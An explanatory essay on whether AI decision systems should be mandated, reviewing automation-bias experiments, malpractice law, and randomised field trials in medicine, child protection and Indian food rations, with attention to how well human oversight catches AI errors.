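The model treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose that in every 100 cases people working alone make one grave error and nine minor ones, while the system makes three of each. If a minor error does one unit of harm and a grave error does ten, the system does 33 units of harm and the people do 19, even though the system makes fewer errors. Grave errors can also take longer to discover. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 law-review article by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, points out that a surgeon who operates because of a false alarm learns fairly quickly that there is no tumour, while a missed tumour may take much longer to discover.

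A mandate can also reduce total harm while increasing it for some patients. Suppose doctors err in 10 per cent of cases for all patients, while an AI system errs in 4 per cent of cases for nine-tenths of patients and 24 per cent for the rest. Requiring the system would lower the overall error rate to 6 per cent but more than double the rate for the smaller group. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that the law should not accept a general improvement that leaves a few patients worse off.

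Requiring the software to be equally accurate for every group might not solve the problem. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a company that finds it more expensive to improve accuracy for one group than for another. Under this requirement, the company may sharply reduce accuracy for the better-served group and raise it only slightly for the other. If insurers also reward doctors for using AI, both groups can end up worse off.

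A mandate can also repeat one error across many sites. Suppose a faulty software update adds two errors per 100 cases, and each hospital handles 1,000 cases a month. One hospital would have 20 extra errors a month, but 100 hospitals required to use the same software would have 2,000. The error rate per case is the same, but no hospital is left working differently, so there are no results to compare that could reveal the fault.

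Froomkin and colleagues call the medical version of this a "diagnostic monoculture". They worry that doctors will act on the machine's diagnoses, hospitals will record the results, and developers will train the next version on those records. If the machine consistently misreads a set of symptoms, the records may contain no cases in which someone tried a different diagnosis. Once someone finds a shared fault, though, a developer can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with the separate mistakes of 1,000 doctors.

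The values of *c* and *w* may change once managers start to rely on the system. Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to keep all their doctors at first and pay for the software as well. Insurers then look for savings, each remaining doctor reviews more cases, and careful review becomes a basic check for absurd results. For the system with a 15 per cent error rate, going from good to thin oversight raises errors from 9.2 to 14.25 per cent, which turns a helpful mandate into a harmful one even though the software and the rule are unchanged. For the 6 per cent system, the same cuts raise errors only from 4.9 to 5.7 per cent, and the doctors no longer needed for review might save more lives elsewhere.

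How insurers pay for review affects this slide. Fooken and colleagues show that when insurers pay a fixed amount per case, another review brings in no money but still takes a doctor's time, so doctors have reason to press for fewer reviews than patients would want. When each review earns a fee, doctors have reason to press for too many.

The last assumption is that people stay as skilled as they were before the mandate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why they may not. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than normal.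 The first generation of operators who monitor the machine can draw on what they learned by doing the job manually, but their successors never had that practice.

Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. If a computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, she calls it an "impossible task" for the operator to judge which of those decisions to accept. Her remedies include a period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail in obvious ways. Since operators of a reliable system rarely have to intervene, the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

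In the model, fading skills lower *c* and raise *h*. Suppose the 15 per cent system starts with good oversight, but after some years reviewers correct only a fifth of its errors, so the total error rate rises from 9.2 to 13.7 per cent. If the same staff would now err in 14 per cent of cases without the system, a manager who switched it off for a month would conclude that it was helping. But it is doing harm compared with the period before the mandate, when staff erred in 10 per cent of cases. A trial that starts years after a system is introduced can therefore make the mandate look better than it is.

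Lost skill matters much less when the system is accurate. Suppose the system with the 6 per cent error rate, under thin oversight, breaks down in one case in 20, and staff who are out of practice get 20 per cent of those cases wrong. The overall error rate is still only 6.4 per cent. The danger is greater where a single breakdown can kill many people, as in an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

### Who takes the blame

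*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident. Early news coverage nonetheless focused on human error. In the model, the operators' decision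 counts towards *w* because they overturned a correct output. They did so because they had the wrong information, which a warning to be more careful would not have corrected.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is closer to the problem Bainbridge described. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots held the nose up when they needed to lower it. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft. Many American reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on that model.

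Blame can affect *a*, *c* and *w*. If investigators blame the operator and look no further, nobody repairs the software or the display, and *a* and *c* stay the same. Reviewers who expect punishment for a wrong override will override less, which lowers both *c* and *w*, while those who expect punishment for missing an error will override more, which may raise both. Being accountable for the result can also raise *c* by making reviewers more careful, if they have time to check.

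Elish does not claim that this happens with every system. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The operator had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault by the time the public heard of it. Elish is also writing about public perception in the United States, not legal liability, and she notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. A mandate could therefore save lives and still lead people to blame operators unfairly.

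*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that no identifiable person was effectively responsible when someone was refused food at Indian ration shops that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. For the model, having nobody to blame may be worse than blaming the wrong person, since nobody then has a personal reason to find the error.

### Malpractice law as a mandate

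Malpractice law could in effect require doctors to use AI, even if no legislature did. Froomkin and colleagues assume that machines have become demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis in some specialty. US courts judge a doctor by what a competent colleague would do, and they are increasingly unwilling to accept common practice as a defence. New technology can therefore become compulsory quickly, as X-rays did for suspected fractures. A doctor who failed to consult the better machine would then be negligent if the diagnosis turned out wrong, and one who overrode it would run a "terrible malpractice risk".

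Under that assumption *a* is below *h*, so the legal pressure at first reduces errors, even if oversight is thin. Harm comes later, as hospitals cut reviewers, fear of lawsuits discourages the remaining ones from intervening, and the system learns from its own diagnoses. With *h* at 10 per cent and thin oversight, a system that began with a 6 per cent error rate would have to exceed 10.5 per cent before the mandate did net harm. A smaller increase would be enough if doctors working without the system would have improved in the meantime.

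The original evidence for a technology may also have been wrong. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this, but malpractice verdicts continued, and about 85 per cent of US births involve the monitors, according to sources that Froomkin and colleagues cite. In such a case, courts rely on an early estimate of *a* and are slow to accept a worse one.

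Berz replies that, in English law, better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use or follow a machine. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in court, whose *h* may be lower. A duty would also require approval by regulators, endorsement by a body such as NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, and enough explanation for the doctor to understand the output. Once those conditions hold, Berz expects a doctor who declines to use the system to give good reasons. The conditions therefore delay the pressure that the American authors describe and make it less likely to apply to a poor system, but do not remove it.

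Liability can also push doctors away from AI. Luan and colleagues study a 2024 US federal rule that bars federally funded health providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In their model, a doctor who fears liability consults AI less often for disadvantaged patients, for whom it is less accurate. If liability rises further, the developer improves accuracy for those patients and doctors' use of the AI recovers. The law's overall effect on how much doctors rely on AI therefore depends on which lawsuits they fear most.

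Froomkin and colleagues propose that courts or legislators define proper care as the machine plus meaningful review by a doctor, and they accept that this would be expensive. Review would be worthwhile for the model's 15 per cent system, where good reviewers prevent nearly six errors in every 100 cases. For the 2 per cent system, it would add one error per 100 cases, and patients would be exposed to that extra risk so that doctors' independent decisions could later reveal the machine's mistakes. By the reasoning of Fooken and colleagues, doctors paid for each review would also have a financial reason to defend the rule after it had stopped helping patients.

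## Experiments on people who check a machine's output

Experimenters can plant errors in a machine's output and count how many people notice them. Early studies tested students on a flight simulator, and recent ones give doctors faulty advice from ChatGPT.

### Students at a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simple simulator with and without a computer that watched the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They also had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of the students, an automated aid announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the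 gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid's correct prompts helped them with the remaining events.

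The aid erred in 12 per cent of events, so someone who always followed it would have scored 88 per cent. The students' own checking gained them less than a point over that. They caught about 47 per cent of the aid's errors, but lost most of that benefit by making mistakes on events where it was right. Under the error model, if their checking had stayed the same, the aid would probably have done net harm once it erred in more than about 23 per cent of events.

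People might make these mistakes because they see the contrary evidence and discount it, or because they never look at it. Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine a cockpit in which a computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a fire in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. They usually chose the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer, which suggests that the students at the simulator had not looked at the gauges. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the students who answered the written question saw both readings side by side and had no other tasks.

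### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists rated about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists, 25 per cent for moderately experienced ones and 46 per cent for the most experienced.

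These figures are weak evidence about current products because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated. The experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. It compared good advice with bad, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the images without advice.

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 made that comparison with a commercial tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to examine mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell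 from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it.

The readers coped much better with false alarms. Among healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the tool and 21 per cent without it. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked the same normal mammogram when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI, although it had highlighted three places on the image. The tool had given those places cancer-suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

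Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the AI had missed than they did when working alone (0.44 fixations a second against 0.47). *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The same habit could explain both results, since a reader who concentrates on the areas the tool marks will find the cancers there and overlook the others. Whether a required tool saves lives would then depend heavily on how many cancers it misses. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham test set, so the study cannot show what would happen in ordinary screening.

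### Doctors and faulty chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to judge their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

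Assessors scored the quality of each doctor's reasoning without knowing which advice the doctor had received. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those with faulty advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice.

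These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case they affected. All the doctors had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether they would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

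Junior doctors may gain the most from these systems and also be the worst at catching their errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased output sharply reduced the benefit. A hospital that required only its junior doctors to use such a model would reach the doctors it helps most, but would need someone more senior to check the results.

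Doctors sometimes follow advice only in part. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis and what dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Those who saw AI recommendations followed good and poor ones at similar rates. But choosing a dose close to a poor recommendation, without copying it exactly, helped preserve the quality of the decision. A rule that required doctors to follow recommendations exactly would remove that protection.

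Advice about what to avoid could also mislead. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, participants chose a treatment it had mentioned in 4.1 per cent of decisions, down from 15.5 per cent.

### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending. Neither is a safety-critical setting, but the experiment tested professionals who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 members of the public, who did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models did not.

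In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from a fair model, some had advice from a generic model, and others had no advice. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told people who had the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

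Despite that warning, the professionals were as likely to follow a generic model as a fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair models removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. The generic models, which favoured men and Germans, turned the preference for women into a preference for men and led to discrimination against Italians.

But even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either kind of model every time, but they earned no more with AI than without it. Some of the generic models' bias still affected their decisions, and they lost most of the benefit of the models' accuracy.

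The payments may explain part of this failure. They rewarded picking the best performer, not treating groups equally, and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 92 per cent against 85. Anyone who corrected for discrimination might therefore have expected to lose money. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of whether people can correct a biased system than of whether they will, since many employers also reward results. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, and recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes as well.

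### Human–AI teams compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so most of the experiments in effect tested human oversight.

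Teams of people and AI beat either working alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection shows both patterns. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. People classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the people who can tell when to trust the AI are those who are good at the task themselves.

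Requiring the AI may not do net harm despite these losses, because people usually worked alone before the mandate. Where the AI was the stronger of the two, teams outperformed people alone by an even larger margin (*g* = 0.74). Like the error model, though, *g* can give a fatal mistake the same weight as a minor one.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked a sample of just 30 at each stage.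 Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that these averages are too pessimistic because most experiments never tell people whether they were right. They re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 collection and found that only ten gave such feedback. Teams in those studies did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (*g* = 0.12), and teams without feedback did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

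The contrast was greater when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people received no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and an uncertain gain when they did (*g* = 0.3). None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so some other feature of the studies that gave it could explain the difference. If feedback does matter, oversight should work better for a nurse who soon learns whether an alarm was real than for a radiologist who may not hear about a missed cancer for years.

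### Attempts to make people check better

Simply telling people to check has had little effect. In another simulator experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. Students who were told that they could verify the aid's instructions obeyed, on average, 3.8 of six wrong ones. Those who were told that they must verify them obeyed 3.3, which was not significantly fewer. Students who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes obeyed 2.6, a significant reduction. No form of training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no measurable difference, and neither did adding a second crew member, who also had multiplication problems to do.

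The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training, but their accuracy still fell substantially. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

A small study found almost no benefit from making people decide before they see the machine's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan asked six radiologists to read 200 mammograms, and secretly altered 30 per cent of an AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1 per cent of the altered cases when they saw it first, and switched to it in 33.9 per cent when they made their own assessment first. Pesapane's team nonetheless recommends an initial reading without AI, which would at least leave a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's rating.

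Those rates fell to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent when the radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. However, this was the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The pooled evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence significantly changed how teams performed, but in their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can also increase trust in wrong recommendations.

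The evidence is better for warnings about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's score on a standard accuracy test, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

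The trial cannot show which of the cues helped. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so the doctors also had a second opinion from machines. Such ratings could strengthen thin oversight cheaply, but they would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

Managers might also keep reviewers alert by planting known errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua that offers some indirect support. Recruiters given a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Planted errors might have a similar effect without making the system's real advice worse, but the experiment did not test this directly.

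Holding people accountable has not reliably improved checking either. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who flew simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

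### What the experiments leave out

Most of these participants could ignore the machine without penalty, and the Pakistani doctors did not have to open its recommendations. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to a rule requiring them to follow the system or to a penalty for overriding it. A brief search of preprints found no other study that did. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) came closer by requiring some students to justify in writing each decision to accept or reject an AI's suggestions about their work. But that rule added the same work to both choices, whereas a mandate with penalties for overriding discourages only rejection.

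*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) offers a theoretical model of such a penalty. In the model, a judge or doctor suffers an extra personal penalty for an error made against the algorithm's advice, and so follows the advice more often. If the penalty for going against one recommendation increases, the designer should generally make the algorithm give that recommendation less often. For example, a hospital that audits every doctor who declines a recommended test would need software that recommends the test less often.

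Under a mandate that punishes overrides, people would therefore probably catch fewer errors than they do in laboratory experiments, but they would also wrongly override fewer correct outputs. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have earned more if they had been forced to follow the models.

Experimenters also chose how often the machine was wrong. In both trials of doctors using ChatGPT, at least one group received faulty advice on half of the cases, and the mammography experiments in Cologne and Milan used error rates of 30 per cent. Pesapane's team says this rate is far higher than a deployed system would produce, and that its results do not estimate how often radiologists are misled in practice. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each one might be harder to catch because reviewers would have less reason to be suspicious.

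Nobody could die from a wrong answer to a written case, either, and real danger might make people more careful. But doctors on a busy ward face interruptions and fatigue that a quiet 75-minute session leaves out. Berger and colleagues also found that the typical study in the 2024 collection lasted only one session and had about 30 tasks, which is too little time for people's own skills to fade.

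## Randomised trials in clinics, child protection and food aid

Four sets of field trials followed real patients, families and ration-card holders. Only the Indian trial randomised whether use of the system was required. In the other three places, researchers compared people served with and without a system's help, and professionals made the final decisions. The trials in those three places show what a system can do under fairly good human oversight, which a mandate may or may not provide.

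### Compulsory fingerprint checks for food rations

India's public distribution system sells subsidised grain to poor households through licensed shops. Some of the grain never reaches them because dealers divert it, a loss economists call leakage. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began requiring a biometric check at the counter. A member of the household pressed a finger on a device, and software compared the print with the household's record in the Aadhaar identity system.

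The state introduced the requirement in stages. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) measured its effects by randomising the order of introduction across 132 sub-districts, which had about 15 million beneficiaries. Dealers and customers in the first group could not opt out, so the comparison with later areas is the nearest thing to a randomised test of a mandate.

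The fingerprint check alone did not measurably reduce leakage. A matching print shows that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the dealer handed over. The check slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the reform fared worse, and the value of their rations fell by about 10 per cent.

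Leakage did fall later, when the state started using the devices' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If the records showed that a dealer should still have stock, the next delivery was smaller, even if the dealer had already sold that grain illegally. Households also received less in this period. The state did not randomise this second reform, so the evidence for its effects is weaker. The economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues complained in Ideas for India that summaries of the study gave the impression that experimental evidence showed biometric checks had reduced leakage. The randomised part of the study contains no such evidence.

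According to Muralidharan and colleagues, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the whole series of reforms, which included more than the randomised check. That total can include both people who missed a month's grain and people who lost it permanently.

Between 2016 and 2018 the state also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire reports that, in the same economists' survey, close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. This figure is a share of the cancelled cards, not of all genuine households, and it is not an effect estimated by the experiment.

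Campaigners and newspapers have linked starvation deaths in Jharkhand to lost rations. The trial measured what households received and what it cost them to collect it, but it did not measure deaths, so it cannot confirm those reports or be used to estimate the number of such deaths.

### A risk score for child-protection teams

In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for most decisions and send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) tested whether a risk score helped the teams choose. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomised 4,681 children by household, so siblings were in the same group.

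For one group, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. The software calculated the score mainly from the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

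The evidence that the score protected children is encouraging but not strong. Children in the group with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, and a simple count of relevant visits gave a less certain result (*p* = 0.10). All six measures were lower in the group with scores, but diagnoses of maltreatment itself were too rare to show a clear difference.

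The teams investigated no more families overall when they saw the score, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than before, so the teams were not simply following the score. But they seem to have chosen better among the reports. Investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards.

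A possible explanation comes from the meeting notes, in which teams with the score wrote more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that these teams didn't have to piece together old records, so they could give more attention to the new report. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

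The score may also have corrected a bias. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. This gap almost disappeared when teams had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also simulated two stricter policies. One would have made investigation compulsory above a high score, as Pittsburgh has done. When teams worked without the tool, the top-scoring children they did not investigate later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so compulsory investigation might have helped many of them. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1, because the teams had already found most of the children the rule was meant to catch.

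The other policy would have let the algorithm choose which 30 per cent of children to investigate. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this policy did no better than teams using the score unless an investigation had an implausibly large benefit. It would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. The policy could also conflict with state law, which requires the county to investigate when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, because a child with no family history of contact can get a low score even in such a case.

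### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with AI-supported screening in a trial of almost 106,000 women. The software sorted scans into those for one radiologist and those for two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The trial's protocol thus made the AI's sorting part of the radiologists' work, but at least one radiologist still read every scan.

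The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 women. This difference could be chance. The researchers tested whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening by more than a small margin, and it met that criterion.

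Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. In women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, detection was 71.1 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without.

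Radiologists achieved this with 44 per cent fewer readings, a result published earlier and repeated in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (the headline is wrong about interval cancers). With two readers per scan, screening 100 women takes 200 readings. A cut of 44 per cent leaves 112, enough to read every scan once and about 12 of them twice. The service mostly dropped second readings of scans that the AI rated as low risk, where there were few cancers for a second reader to find.

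The Swedish radiologists' oversight was not thin, because they had fewer readings to do and the AI directed second readings to the scans most likely to need them. They may still have overlooked some cancers that the AI missed, as readers did in the Nottingham experiment. If so, the extra cancers they found with the AI's help outnumbered the ones they overlooked.

A summary for doctors by epocrates suggests that "AI-enabled single reading" may be a viable alternative to two readers. This suggestion goes further than the trial, which kept two readers for the riskiest scans. A health service that dropped the second reader altogether would be using an untested system.

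The trial did not show whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. Some of the additional cancers it detected may never have caused illness. But ecancer reports that women screened with AI had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers over the next two years, which suggests at least some of the additional detections mattered.

### Warnings for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal. A red signal opens a warning that they must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

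One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant who otherwise "would have just gone home."

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinical officers access to the tool. Doctors then reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which group each visit came from. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 in every 100 visits, so they were still common with the tool. Two doctors who reviewed the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

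Simply installing the tool had achieved little. In the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues whose warnings were recorded but not displayed. Treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached staff and sent each officer a score for unresolved warnings and a ranking among colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. The scores and rankings put social pressure on officers to respond to the warnings, although they could still overrule them. Penda did not randomise the coaching and gave it only to officers with the tool, so some of the improvement may have come from the coaching rather than the AI.

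Better records did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40 per cent of patients answered. One death in each group prompted a safety report. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red warnings, but the display was unreliable at that stage and the officer may never have seen them. In the other group, where the software's warnings were hidden, it had flagged a young adult with chest pain who died. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

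Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test of patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent).

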